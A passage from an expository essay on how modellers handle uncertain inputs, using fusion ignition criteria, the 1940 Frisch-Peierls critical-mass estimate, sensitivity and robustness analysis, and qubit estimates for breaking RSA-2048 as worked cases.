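This is because the formula describes fuel that jumps to its final temperature, stays there for a time τ and absorbs every alpha particle. In a real capsule, the only duration experimenters can measure is how long the fuel emits neutrons. About half of the alpha particles appear after the peak of the burn, too late to help because the fuel is already expanding and cooling. About 7% of the alpha energy escapes from the hot spot, and igniting the cold fuel around it takes about 1.4 times as much alpha energy as the simple balance assumes. Together these effects raise the requirement by a factor of 2 × 1.4 / 0.93, or about 3.

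With this correction, the February shot needed about 2.8 × 10^21 and narrowly missed. The August shot was hotter, so it needed only about 8 × 10^20, and it reached 1.4 × 10^21. In 2021 Wurzel and Hsu divided the measured durations by three, but in their update they multiplied the threshold by three instead. This does not change which shots pass, but it shows the gap between the ideal and the real requirement.

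The simple formula held as a necessary condition, since nothing ignited below the threshold it gave, but as a forecast it would have underestimated what NIF had to achieve. Nobody could have derived the factor of 3 from the energy balance alone, because it depends on how a particular kind of capsule collapses and flies apart.

### What the balance left out

The model's biggest omission is a way to predict τ, which it takes as an input. Lawson could calculate how long a plasma had to hold its heat, but not whether a real plasma would hold it that long. In magnetic machines, turbulence carries much of the heat outwards, and it is very hard to predict. In 1982 physicists found that a plasma suddenly becomes calmer and retains heat better once the heating power is high enough. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that they could not reliably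 calculate how much power this takes until a Swiss group published a model in 2026. Lawson's equation gave no indication of this better state, which designers of magnetic reactors now count on.

ITER shows how far a real plasma can differ from the ideal balance. Its projected n × τ at 20 keV is 3.7 × 10^20, more than twice the value in the table, but its stated goal is a gain of 10, not ignition. The projected figures are for the centre of the plasma, and the rest is cooler and less dense.

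Efficiency is easier to handle, because a modeller can write a second balance for the whole power station. The station must produce enough electricity to run its own heating system. If it converts a fraction a of its heat into electricity, and a fraction b of that electricity reaches the plasma or target as heating energy, it breaks even when a × b × (gain + 1) = 1. Wurzel and Hsu take a as 0.4 for a steam plant. They take b as 0.7 for magnetic fusion and 0.1 for future lasers, which gives break-even gains of about 2.6 and 24. A station would need a higher gain to have electricity to sell, and they suggest at least 20 for magnetic fusion and 100 for lasers.

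NIF is much further from powering itself than its gain of 4 suggests. Its lasers draw about 300 MJ of electricity to deliver 2 MJ of light, so b is about 0.007, and a power station with those lasers would need a gain of around 360 just to run itself. According to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), NIF's researchers hope for yields above 30 MJ after an upgrade, but 30 MJ is still only a tenth of the electricity the lasers use.

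Neither balance has a term for materials or money. The neutrons carry 80% of the energy and damage the reactor wall. Tritium decays with a half-life of 12.3 years and is very rare in nature, so a reactor has to make its own. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) lists wall damage and tritium production as unsolved problems, along with lasers that fire several times a second and targets cheap enough to use at that rate. NIF cost about $3.5 billion and ITER has cost more than $25 billion. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs that are further from Lawson's conditions than tokamaks or NIF, because they expect those designs to be cheaper and easier to turn into a product. They may be wrong, but the choice is reasonable, because a machine close to ignition can still be far from a saleable power station.

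### Why the target lasted and the estimates did not

Lawson derived his requirement using only the conservation of energy, the rate at which hot nuclei fuse and the rate at which hot electrons radiate. Physicists could measure fusion rates without a reactor, by firing a beam of nuclei at a target. But to estimate how to meet the requirement, they needed to know how plasma behaves under reactor conditions, which nobody had yet observed.

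In the early 1960s John Nuckolls, a Livermore physicist, estimated that laser fusion would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Livermore's director Kim Budil recalled that Nuckolls had worked with a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation. In one dimension, the fuel capsule stays perfectly round as it collapses, but a real capsule develops ripples that mix the shell into the fuel. The first shot with a gain above 1 took two million joules, so the laser estimate was too low by a factor of 2,000, while the threshold for igniting the fuel had changed by only a factor of 3.

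Dates were also hard to predict. NIF's researchers had been aiming for a gain above 1 since 2009 and made their first serious attempts in 2011 and 2012, but they needed another decade to improve their capsules, simulations and measurements. When Wurzel and Hsu updated their charts in 2025, they postponed the expected dates for ITER to 2039 and for SPARC, a smaller private tokamak, to 2027, but they did not change the curves showing what a magnetic machine must achieve.

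## Working with poorly known numbers: the 1940 estimate for an atomic bomb

John Lawson could put measured reaction rates into his energy balance, but modellers often have to guess some of the numbers in a sound equation. The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had to do this in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (March 1940), which estimates how much uranium an atomic bomb would need. Their estimate was about 75 times too small, but much of what they concluded from it was right.

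Frisch and Peierls were refugees working at the University of Birmingham in Britain. According to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, they wrote the first technical description of nuclear weapons to reach senior officials in Britain or the United States. The bomb's size mattered greatly because it affected how the bomb could be delivered. In 1939 Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb could destroy a port but might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

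### The estimate

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons. These can split other nuclei, but some escape through the surface of the uranium first. A larger sphere of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because volume grows faster than surface area. The *critical mass* is the mass at which the neutrons gained from fission just replace the ones that escape. Like Lawson's criterion, it comes from balancing a gain against a loss.

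To calculate it, Frisch and Peierls needed to know how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. This depends on the *cross section*, which is the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. They assumed 10^-23 cm², or 10 barns in the unit physicists use. They took the density of the metal as 15 g/cm³, which means about 3.8 × 10^22 nuclei in each cubic centimetre. The average distance to a collision, called the mean free path, is then:

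1 / (3.8 × 10^22 × 10^-23) = 2.6 cm

Peierls had published formulas for the critical radius in 1939 without putting any numbers into them. He and Frisch now assumed that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons and that neutrons never bounce off nuclei. This gave them a critical radius of 0.8 times the mean free path, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 39 cm³ and weighs about 600 g.

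### Two mistakes that partly cancelled

The correct critical mass for a sphere of pure uranium-235 is about 46 kg. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) traces the error to the cross section, which is 1.2 barns for fast neutrons, not the memorandum's 10. In the memorandum's model, the critical mass varies as the inverse cube of the cross section. Halving the cross section doubles the mean free path, which doubles the radius and makes the sphere eight times as heavy.

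| Fission cross section | Where the value comes from | Critical mass in the memorandum's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 barns | Frisch and Peierls's assumption | 0.6 kg |
| 1.7 barns | The physical size of the nucleus | 120 kg |
| 1.2 barns | Modern measurements | 350 kg |
| 0.4 barns | A measurement published in 1939 | 9,400 kg |

With the correct cross section, the model gives 350 kg, more than seven times too much, mainly because it leaves out scattering. A neutron that bounces around inside the metal takes longer to get out and has more chances to split a nucleus. Ignoring scattering therefore made the estimate too high, and smaller errors in the density and the number of neutrons raised it slightly further. The exaggerated cross section had the opposite effect and made the estimate far too low.

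The last row of the table shows that a better input doesn't always give a better answer when the model has another flaw. The American physicist Merle Tuve had measured fission in ordinary uranium, and his result implied about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. If Frisch and Peierls had used this real measurement, they would have overestimated the critical mass by a factor of 200, a worse error than the one they made.

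Because one assumption was too generous and the other too harsh, their 600 g also couldn't serve as a limit in either direction.

### The dispute over the 10 barns

Historians of physics disagree about why Frisch and Peierls chose 10 barns. Their memorandum mentions only "rather simple theoretical arguments" that almost every collision causes fission. Mark Chadwick suspects they were influenced by a measurement made in Paris by a physicist named Goldstein, who found 10 to 11 barns for ordinary uranium. But Goldstein had measured collisions of every kind, not just fission. Reed says in *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* that Frisch and Peierls derived the figure from scattering theory. He returned to the data behind their choice in *Comments on the Physics of the Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (2022).

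Chadwick's explanation fits the memorandum's wording well. If almost every collision causes fission, measuring all collisions also measures fission. The exaggerated cross section and the missing scattering would then have come from the same mistake.

Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, argues that 10 barns was a reasonable choice at the time. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is much harsher, calling the figure an invention twenty times larger than the known value. It also notes that physicists already knew that uranium scatters neutrons strongly. In this account, Frisch needed both wrong assumptions to get an answer from Peierls's approximate solution, and the factor of 0.8 follows directly from them.

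Tuve's measurement counts against Pearson's defence, because it appeared in a paper by Niels Bohr and John Wheeler that Frisch and Peierls knew. But it was three times too low, so nobody in 1940 had the right number. In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed calls the analysis "fundamentally sound" despite the low estimate. He had already tested Peierls's 1939 formulas with modern inputs. The formulas apply to two opposite extremes and uranium-235 falls between them, but averaging their results gives a critical mass only about 14% above the figure from the method later used at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Nearly all of the error in the 1940 estimate therefore came from the input numbers and the decision to ignore scattering.

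### What survived an error of 75 times

The conclusion that an aircraft could carry the bomb held despite the error. A sphere 75 times as heavy is only about four times as wide, and the correct critical mass of 46 kg is a fifth of the weight of a typical 500-pound bomb of the time. In 1941 the British government's MAUD committee, which the memorandum had prompted, used Peierls's formulas to estimate a critical mass of about 9 kg. This was 15 times the original figure but still only about a fifth of the correct one. The committee concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war.

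Conclusions that depended on the amount of uranium were much less accurate. Frisch and Peierls suggested 1 kg as a suitable size for a bomb, which is far below the real critical mass. They also thought that separating enough uranium-235 would take several months in the best case, and that the plant could be small enough to avoid attention. Producing enough uranium-235 became the main challenge of the uranium bomb project. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed tens of thousands of people, and substantial amounts did not begin to reach Los Alamos until late 1944.

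Frisch and Peierls had warned of this weakness in their memorandum. They named the critical size as the only uncertainty, said that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build, and proposed separating a small amount of uranium to settle the question. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron and was a member of the MAUD committee, saw that 10 barns was far above Tuve's result. He set up a programme with Frisch at Liverpool to measure the cross section.

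### The consequences they derived

Frisch and Peierls also worked out what would follow if the bomb existed. It would destroy the centre of a big city. The wind would carry its radioactive products for miles, so an attacker probably could not use it without killing large numbers of civilians. No shelter would be both effective and practical on a large scale. They therefore concluded that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one, and that Britain should start work at once because it could not catch up in time if it waited.

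Most of these predictions depended on the energy and radioactivity that fission releases, which physicists already knew fairly well, rather than on the exact critical mass. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did destroy the centres of both cities. The memorandum had put the energy at about 1,000 tons of dynamite, which Reed calls very conservative. He also thinks the advice about a counter-threat anticipated the Cold War, when the nuclear powers relied on this kind of deterrence.

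The prediction about radioactivity was only partly right. Frisch and Peierls expected radiation to kill anyone who entered the area, even days after the explosion. Many people entered Hiroshima and Nagasaki within days and survived, because both bombs had exploded high in the air and little radioactive material came down nearby. Bombs that explode near the ground produce more local fallout, and in 1954 fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat more than 100 km away. The memorandum had named the behaviour of the radioactive material after the explosion as the main source of uncertainty.

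Predictions about what people would do were less reliable. Frisch and Peierls thought the civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use, but in 1945 the British government consented to its use against Japan. They also feared that Germany was already developing the weapon. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) finds that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear theorist, worked on reactors and apparently did not calculate a bomb's critical size until August 1945, when he was a prisoner in England. Frisch and Peierls argued that Britain would need a counter-threat if Germany had the bomb. That reasoning could be sound even though Germany had no bomb, but the physics in their memorandum could not establish whether it had one.

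### Finding the numbers that matter

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing one parameter at a time to see how much the conclusion changes. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) demonstrates it on an imaginary public project with a net value of £582,000. The value falls to £507,000 if equipment costs are 20% higher than expected and to £432,000 if they are 40% higher, so the project is still worth doing in both cases.

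The next step is to find the *switching value*, the value of a parameter at which the decision would change. The project needs an initial investment of £2 million and would stop being worthwhile if this rose 29% to £2.58 million. Equipment costs would have to rise by about 155% to have the same effect. An analyst with limited time should therefore check the investment figure first, even if the equipment costs are less certain.

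The same calculation works for the bomb. Suppose the decision depends on whether a British Wellington bomber, which could carry about two tonnes, could lift the uranium. In the memorandum's model, the critical mass reaches two tonnes when the cross section falls to about 0.7 barns. That is between Tuve's value of 0.4 and the true value of 1.2, so the uncertainty could change the decision, and a new measurement was worth making. The work of separating the uranium has no such threshold, because it grows steadily with the critical mass.

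Changing one parameter at a time can miss what happens when several change together. In the bomb model, adding scattering while keeping the cross section at 10 barns lowers the estimated mass below 600 g, and correcting the cross section without adding scattering raises it to 350 kg. Only changing both brings the estimate close to 46 kg.

Changing one parameter at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of parameters grows. Suppose each parameter can lie between −1 and 1, with a best guess of 0. The possible combinations fill a box. Changing one parameter at a time never moves further than 1 from the centre, so every test lies inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With two parameters, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square, but with ten it fills only 0.25% of the box. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* also uses geometry to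 show how inefficient the method is, and describes it as the most popular form of sensitivity analysis. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers and found that 42% did not explore the possible combinations properly.

### Using ranges in place of single values

The alternative is to give each uncertain number a range and vary them all at once. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how much difference this can make. The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars but shows no sign of other civilisations. The paper's toy example multiplies nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2, to get the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star.

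Using the middle value of 0.1 for every factor gives a probability of one in a billion for each star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^-44. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range and repeats the calculation many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases. The average probability per star is the same in both calculations, but a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny, and the single-value calculation leaves out that case.

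A simulation of this kind can also show which parameters matter. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) tried 100,000 combinations of eight parameters and kept those that made contact with another civilisation unlikely. In these, the time before life appears and the time it stays primitive were usually long. The other six parameters could lie almost anywhere in their ranges.

The results are only as good as the ranges, and a range based on physical limits and conflicting measurements is usually safer than one based on a single expert's confidence. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, estimated the fission cross section of uranium-235 at 2 barns, with an uncertainty of 0.5. The true value, 1.2 barns, lies outside that range. James Chadwick had reasoned more cautiously. He suspected that Tuve's value of 0.4 barns was too low because it was far below the physical size of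 the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. He also remembered that Bohr did not expect fission cross sections to exceed that size, which is correct for fast neutrons. A range from 0.4 to 1.7 barns contains the true value and excludes 10 barns.

### When several models agree

Ranges account for uncertain numbers, but the equations may also be wrong. The ecologist Richard Levins proposed a test for this in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of a complicated system contains false assumptions, so a result might come from those assumptions rather than from the system. Levins therefore studied the same problem with several models that simplified it in different ways, and called a result robust if they all led to it.

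His example was the claim that species in unpredictable environments evolve to cope with a wider range of conditions. He reached it with a model of two habitats, a model of a continuous range of environments, and a simple genetic model. The claim that faster-multiplying species have smaller average populations failed the test. It follows from a standard equation of population growth in a changing environment, but adding a constant rate of death from predators can reverse it.

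*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) gives a clearer example. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the average number of predators is r/a and that of prey is m/(ab), where r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves fewer predators and more prey. The model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever. Adding a limit on the number of prey removes this second prediction, but the pesticide still shifts the balance towards the prey, as it does in a model where predators can get full.

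Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models guarantees a true result only if at least one of them is known to be true. Otherwise, the models may agree only because they share a mistake. Modellers rely on this kind of agreement, called robustness, because all their models are simplified, so they don't have that guarantee when they need it.

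Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that Orzack and Sober had misunderstood his method. His models share a core that the modeller believes or wants to test, and differ in their other assumptions. If the core leads to the same result under every plausible set of other assumptions, the result comes from the core. Observation is still needed to find out whether the core is true. This answers the objection but weakens the claim, because a modeller who is wrong about the core will get the same wrong answer from every model.

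*Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) reports that philosophers still disagree about whether agreement between models is evidence in itself. In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris (2021) explains why such agreement can seem more convincing than it is. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the person on them almost certainly weighs 300 pounds, because the person's weight causes every reading. The facts about a predator or a bomb do not cause models to agree in this way, so the models' agreement needs another explanation.

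Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement, because it shows that the result depends on a choice the modeller made. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) describes how the sociologist Cristobal Young reran well-known statistical studies linking religion to economic growth and found that their results disappeared under other plausible models.

The bomb estimate fits Orzack and Sober's warning. Physicists made at least seven attempts to calculate critical sizes between 1939 and 1945, using several methods. Comparing two of these methods in 1940 could have exposed a flaw in the equations, but if both had assumed a fission cross section of 10 barns and no scattering, both would have given a critical mass far too small. Los Alamos later measured the inputs directly, and by 1945 had reduced uncertainties that often exceeded 25–50% to less than 5–10% in many cases.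 Its first estimates of the critical mass were close to the final ones, but Mark Chadwick attributes this to luck, because better measurements lowered the estimated fission cross section and raised the estimated number of neutrons per fission, and the two corrections roughly cancelled.

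## When the requirement depends on the assumed design: quantum computers and encryption

The critical mass of uranium-235 is a fact of nature, so physicists could replace their guesses with measurements. The number of components a quantum computer needs to break today's encryption depends instead on how engineers build the machine. Between 2019 and October 2026, published estimates of that number fell from 20 million to about 23,000, although nobody has built any of the machines these estimates are based on.

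All of these figures are estimates for particular designs, so a machine of another kind might need fewer components. No known law sets a useful minimum size for the machine, the way conservation of energy sets a minimum for Lawson's ignition threshold. Nobody has even proved that breaking the encryption takes a quantum computer. No known method is fast enough on an ordinary computer, but one might exist.

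### What Shor showed in 1994

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. Anyone who could recover the primes from N could read messages encrypted with it.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers. To factor a number N, his method uses the repeating pattern in the remainders when successive powers of another number, g, are divided by N. If N is 15 and g is 7, the remainders for 7, 7², 7³ and 7⁴ are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the cycle starts again, so its period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5, and these are the prime factors of 15. Some choices of g fail, and the user then tries another. An ordinary computer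 can do every step quickly except finding the period, which is enormous when N has 2,048 bits.

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It can therefore calculate the remainders for a combination of many exponents at once. A measurement gives only one outcome, but Shor's method makes the possible outcomes reinforce or cancel one another so the result contains information about the period.

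Shor also worked out that, for an n-bit number, the number of qubits grows in proportion to n and the number of operations in proportion to n³. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) compares this result with a later circuit for RSA-2048, which uses about 6,190 qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and these gates account for most of the running time. Shor's result would still be true if the circuit needed a thousand times as many qubits and gates, so nobody could use it to work out how big a machine to expect.

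The 6,190 qubits in that circuit never make errors. Good physical qubits make about one error per thousand operations, and the calculation takes billions of operations. In 1995 and 1996 theorists showed that many physical qubits can act together as one reliable *logical qubit*, provided their error rate is below a threshold. In the *surface code*, the standard method, each logical qubit is a square patch of physical qubits. The machine repeatedly compares neighbouring qubits to detect errors, and each round of comparisons is called a *cycle*. A patch with a greater *distance*, d, makes fewer errors but needs more physical qubits, about 2(d + 1)².

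### Adding up the machine

Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, calculated the size of a complete machine. Gidney, a researcher at Google, made four assumptions about the hardware:

- The qubits form a square grid, and each connects only to its nearest neighbours.
- Every operation has an error rate of 0.1%.
- A surface-code cycle takes 1 microsecond.
- The control system takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement.

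One run of the algorithm takes about 12 hours and uses fewer than 1,600 logical qubits. At a million cycles per second, that gives about 6.9 × 10^13 opportunities for a logical qubit to fail. If the probability of failure at each opportunity is 10^-15, about 93% of runs will contain no error. That failure rate requires patches of distance 25, which contain 2 × 26² = 1,352 physical qubits each.

Most of the logical qubits hold the exponent and sit idle for much of the run. Gidney stores these more densely by adding checks that span many patches, which lets each patch be smaller. This reduces the number of physical qubits needed for each one to 430.

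| Part of the machine | Number | Physical qubits each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle logical qubits | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active logical qubits | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace patches | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | | | 897,864 |

The workspace includes six "factories", which produce the special quantum states that Toffoli gates use up. Dense storage has the largest effect on the total. Without it, the idle qubits would occupy ordinary patches, and the machine would need about 2.1 million physical qubits.

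Gidney reported the result as under a million physical qubits, which left a margin of about 100,000 in case the dense storage worked less well while the computer was reading from it. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, later simulated the circuit and counted 1,435 logical qubits at its peak, 24 more than in the sum above. Adding 24 active logical qubits would take about 32,000 physical qubits, which the margin covers.

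Breaking one key takes 9.2 runs on average. Allowing for runs spoiled by errors, the total is 4.96 days, which Gidney rounded up to a week.

### Twenty times fewer qubits on the same hardware

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, made the same four assumptions and estimated 20 million qubits, so the twentyfold fall came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. The improvements included dense storage and factories that take up 12 patches each instead of 120.

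The third was a new way of doing the arithmetic. For many years, the best known methods needed at least 1.5n logical qubits to factor an n-bit number. Many assumed that n was the minimum, because calculating with n-bit numbers seemed to require a register of n qubits. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a method that uses slightly more than n/2. It works with remainders modulo thousands of small primes and keeps only an approximate total, so it never has to store a full n-bit result and doesn't need the n-qubit register that earlier designs required.

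The method initially needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney reduced the method's count to 6.5 billion, which made it practical to combine the method with the other savings.

Part of the fall in qubits came from accepting a longer running time. The 2025 design would need a twentieth as many qubits as the 2019 one but take about 15 times as long. Multiplying qubits by running time gives 5.9 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and about 4.5 million for the 2025 one, a saving of only a quarter. An executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days* mistakenly called the result a 20-fold speedup.

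### What happened when others changed the hardware

Gidney wrote that he saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten "without changing the physical assumptions". Less than a year later, other groups changed those assumptions and estimated that fewer than 100,000 qubits would be enough.

In February 2026 the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum published a design that keeps Gidney's error rate, cycle time and reaction time but gives up the square grid. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, estimate that it would break RSA-2048 in a month with fewer than 100,000 qubits. The factoring algorithm is essentially Gidney's, so nearly all of the reduction in qubits comes from a different family of error-correcting codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block. A storage block in Pinnacle uses 1,020 physical qubits to hold 16 logical ones, or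 about 64 each, compared with 430 in Gidney's dense storage. However, this saving requires a different kind of chip, because the machine has to compare qubits that are not neighbours, which a square grid cannot do directly.

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses codes of the same general kind in a machine that holds individual atoms in laser beams and moves them next to each other when they need to interact. The 10,000 in the title refers to elliptic-curve encryption, another common system with shorter keys. RSA-2048 would take between 11,033 and 13,255 atoms. These small designs run Gidney's circuit, so the number of qubits falls because of the codes and hardware that can use them, not because of a better factoring algorithm. The error rate has to be slightly lower than Gidney's.

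The atomic machine is also much slower. Cain and colleagues assume a 1-millisecond cycle, a thousand times longer than Gidney's. With 13,255 atoms, each Toffoli gate takes about 0.13 seconds, so 6.5 billion gates would take about 27 years. The version with 11,033 atoms would take about a century. A larger version with 102,000 atoms could finish in 97 days by running many gates at once, but its design relies on codes and parallel operations that the team had not yet fully worked out.

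The Paris company Alice & Bob changed the qubit itself. Ordinary qubits suffer from bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the relation between 0 and 1 when a qubit combines them. A *cat qubit* stores information in photons inside a superconducting circuit. Adding photons makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) assume that bit flips never happen, so the machine has to correct only phase flips. They estimate a requirement of 22,593 cat qubits and 3.14 days.

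They again use a version of Gidney's algorithm, but they rebuild its addition circuit for cat qubits. With a simple error-correcting code, their machine would need 49,649 cat qubits, about an eighteenth of Gidney's total. A denser code would cut that number by more than half.

Their paper also estimates how the requirement changes under different assumptions. Doubling the assumed rate of phase flips, from 0.05% to 0.1%, raises it only to 25,673 cat qubits. The assumption about bit flips matters more. The design assumes that a qubit lasts about 100 years on average before one occurs. If it lasts only an hour, the machine needs extra protection and about 45,000 cat qubits.

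| Date and hardware | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, square grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025, square grid | under 1 million | about 5 days |
| February 2026, long-range connections | under 100,000 | 1 month |
| March 2026, movable atoms, small version | 13,255 | about 27 years |
| March 2026, movable atoms, fast version | 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026, cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

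These designs don't contradict Gidney, because each changes at least one of his assumptions. But anyone who remembered only that a million qubits was close to the limit would have been wrong within a year. Algorithms and codes can also improve a lot within one type of hardware. Alice & Bob estimated in 2023 that 350,000 cat qubits would be needed, according to ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*.

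### Fewer qubits may be harder to build

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026), a group led by Google researchers, including Gidney, responded to the smaller superconducting designs. On the flat chips Google already makes, each qubit connects to four neighbours. Pinnacle requires ten connections per qubit, which no flat layout can fit without crossings. The group argues that a chip with this many connections may be harder to manufacture with low enough error rates than a bigger chip with simpler wiring.

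This is a serious objection, because Webster and colleagues add connections while holding the error rate at 0.1%. If the extra wiring made the qubits less reliable, the design would soon stop working. In the formula they fitted to their simulations, the logical error rate is proportional to the physical error rate raised to the power d/2 + 0.47, where d is the code distance. At their distance of 24, doubling the physical error rate would make logical errors about 5,700 times as frequent.

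Babbush and colleagues also point out that these codes lack an efficient decoder, the software that works out which errors have occurred. A decoder has to keep up with the machine while it runs. Webster and colleagues used an exact decoding method in their simulations and left a fast one to future work.

The Google group estimates that a flat chip would need half a million qubits to break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption. It considers such a chip better understood and probably easier to build than a smaller Pinnacle-style machine. That may be right, but nobody has built either, and Google has a commercial interest in flat chips, just as Alice & Bob has in cat qubits. The argument about wiring is also weaker against machines that use atoms as qubits, because they can move the atoms to wherever they need them.

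### Acting before the machine exists

Organisations have to replace RSA before a working machine exists, because replacement takes years and an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and installing new encryption takes seven. To protect every record, the hospital has to start installing it 17 years before the first machine that can break RSA-2048.

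The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published replacement standards designed to resist quantum computers. In a 2024 draft, it proposed discouraging vulnerable systems after 2030 and prohibiting them after 2035. Gidney supports both dates. He does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he does not want security to depend on progress being slow. According to Computer Weekly, regulators are also pressing financial institutions to replace RSA-2048 by 2035.

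Design estimates help planners interpret hardware companies' promises. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that IBM aims to build a 100,000-qubit computer by 2033. That machine would need about nine times as many qubits to break RSA-2048 by Gidney's 2025 estimate. It would have just enough by the Pinnacle estimate, if it also had the right connections and error rate. A new design can therefore change how dangerous a planned machine looks, even if the plan for the machine stays the same.

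Babbush and colleagues worry that people who overestimate the resources needed to break their encryption will put off replacing it. They therefore published the size of their improved circuits for breaking elliptic-curve encryption but kept the circuits secret. They also released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the circuits exist without learning how they work.

The type of hardware also affects which defences are most urgent. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, and a payment waits about ten minutes on average before the network records it. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast superconducting machine could find the private key in about nine minutes, soon enough to redirect some payments. The fastest atomic design of Cain and colleagues would take about ten days. An attacker could use it to steal money from accounts whose public keys had been visible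 for a long time, but not to intercept a payment before it is recorded. If slow machines come first, Bitcoin users can reduce the risk for a while by not reusing keys. They would need stronger measures at once against fast machines.

### How to read a design estimate

It helps to find an estimate's list of assumptions first. Gidney and Ekerå warn that assuming a cycle five times as fast reduces the qubit-days by a factor of five, even if the method is no better. A drop from one estimate to the next shows progress in algorithms only if both are for the same problem on similar hardware.

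The next step is to check whether existing machines meet the assumptions. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) replaces the usual assumed error rate of 0.1% with rates measured on superconducting hardware. The median requirement for RSA-2048 rises to about 4.6 times the usual figure, and the 90% range spans a factor of about 40. The range is wide because patches must grow rapidly as the error rate approaches the threshold. In a common approximation with a threshold of 1%, raising the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the number of physical qubits per logical qubit, and raising it from 0.1% to 0.5% multiplies that number by 11.

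If the assumptions do hold, the figure is best treated as an upper limit that may fall. In November 2026, Sharma and Lau reduced the number of Toffoli gates by 15% with 1,461 logical qubits and by 46% with 1,806, compared with the best version of Gidney's circuit of the same size. They changed only the algorithm, but the benefit still depends on the machine, because one of their changes speeds up a square-grid computer and slows down a small atomic one.

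The last question is what would be hard to manufacture, which may not be the number in the headline. The cat-qubit design needs far fewer qubits than Gidney's, but each must go about 100 years without a bit flip. The company has reached 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. That is about a million times too short, but adding photons lengthens the time exponentially, so the gap is less daunting than it sounds. For atoms, the main difficulty is getting many of them to compute together quickly.

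| Design | What it demands | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | About 900,000 qubits with 0.1% errors | Chips with up to about 1,100 qubits |
| Pinnacle | Ten connections per qubit and a fast decoder | Four connections per qubit on Google's chips |
| Movable atoms | At least 11,000 atoms, with 1-millisecond cycles | Computation with up to 500 atoms, at several milliseconds per cycle; 6,100 atoms trapped without computing |
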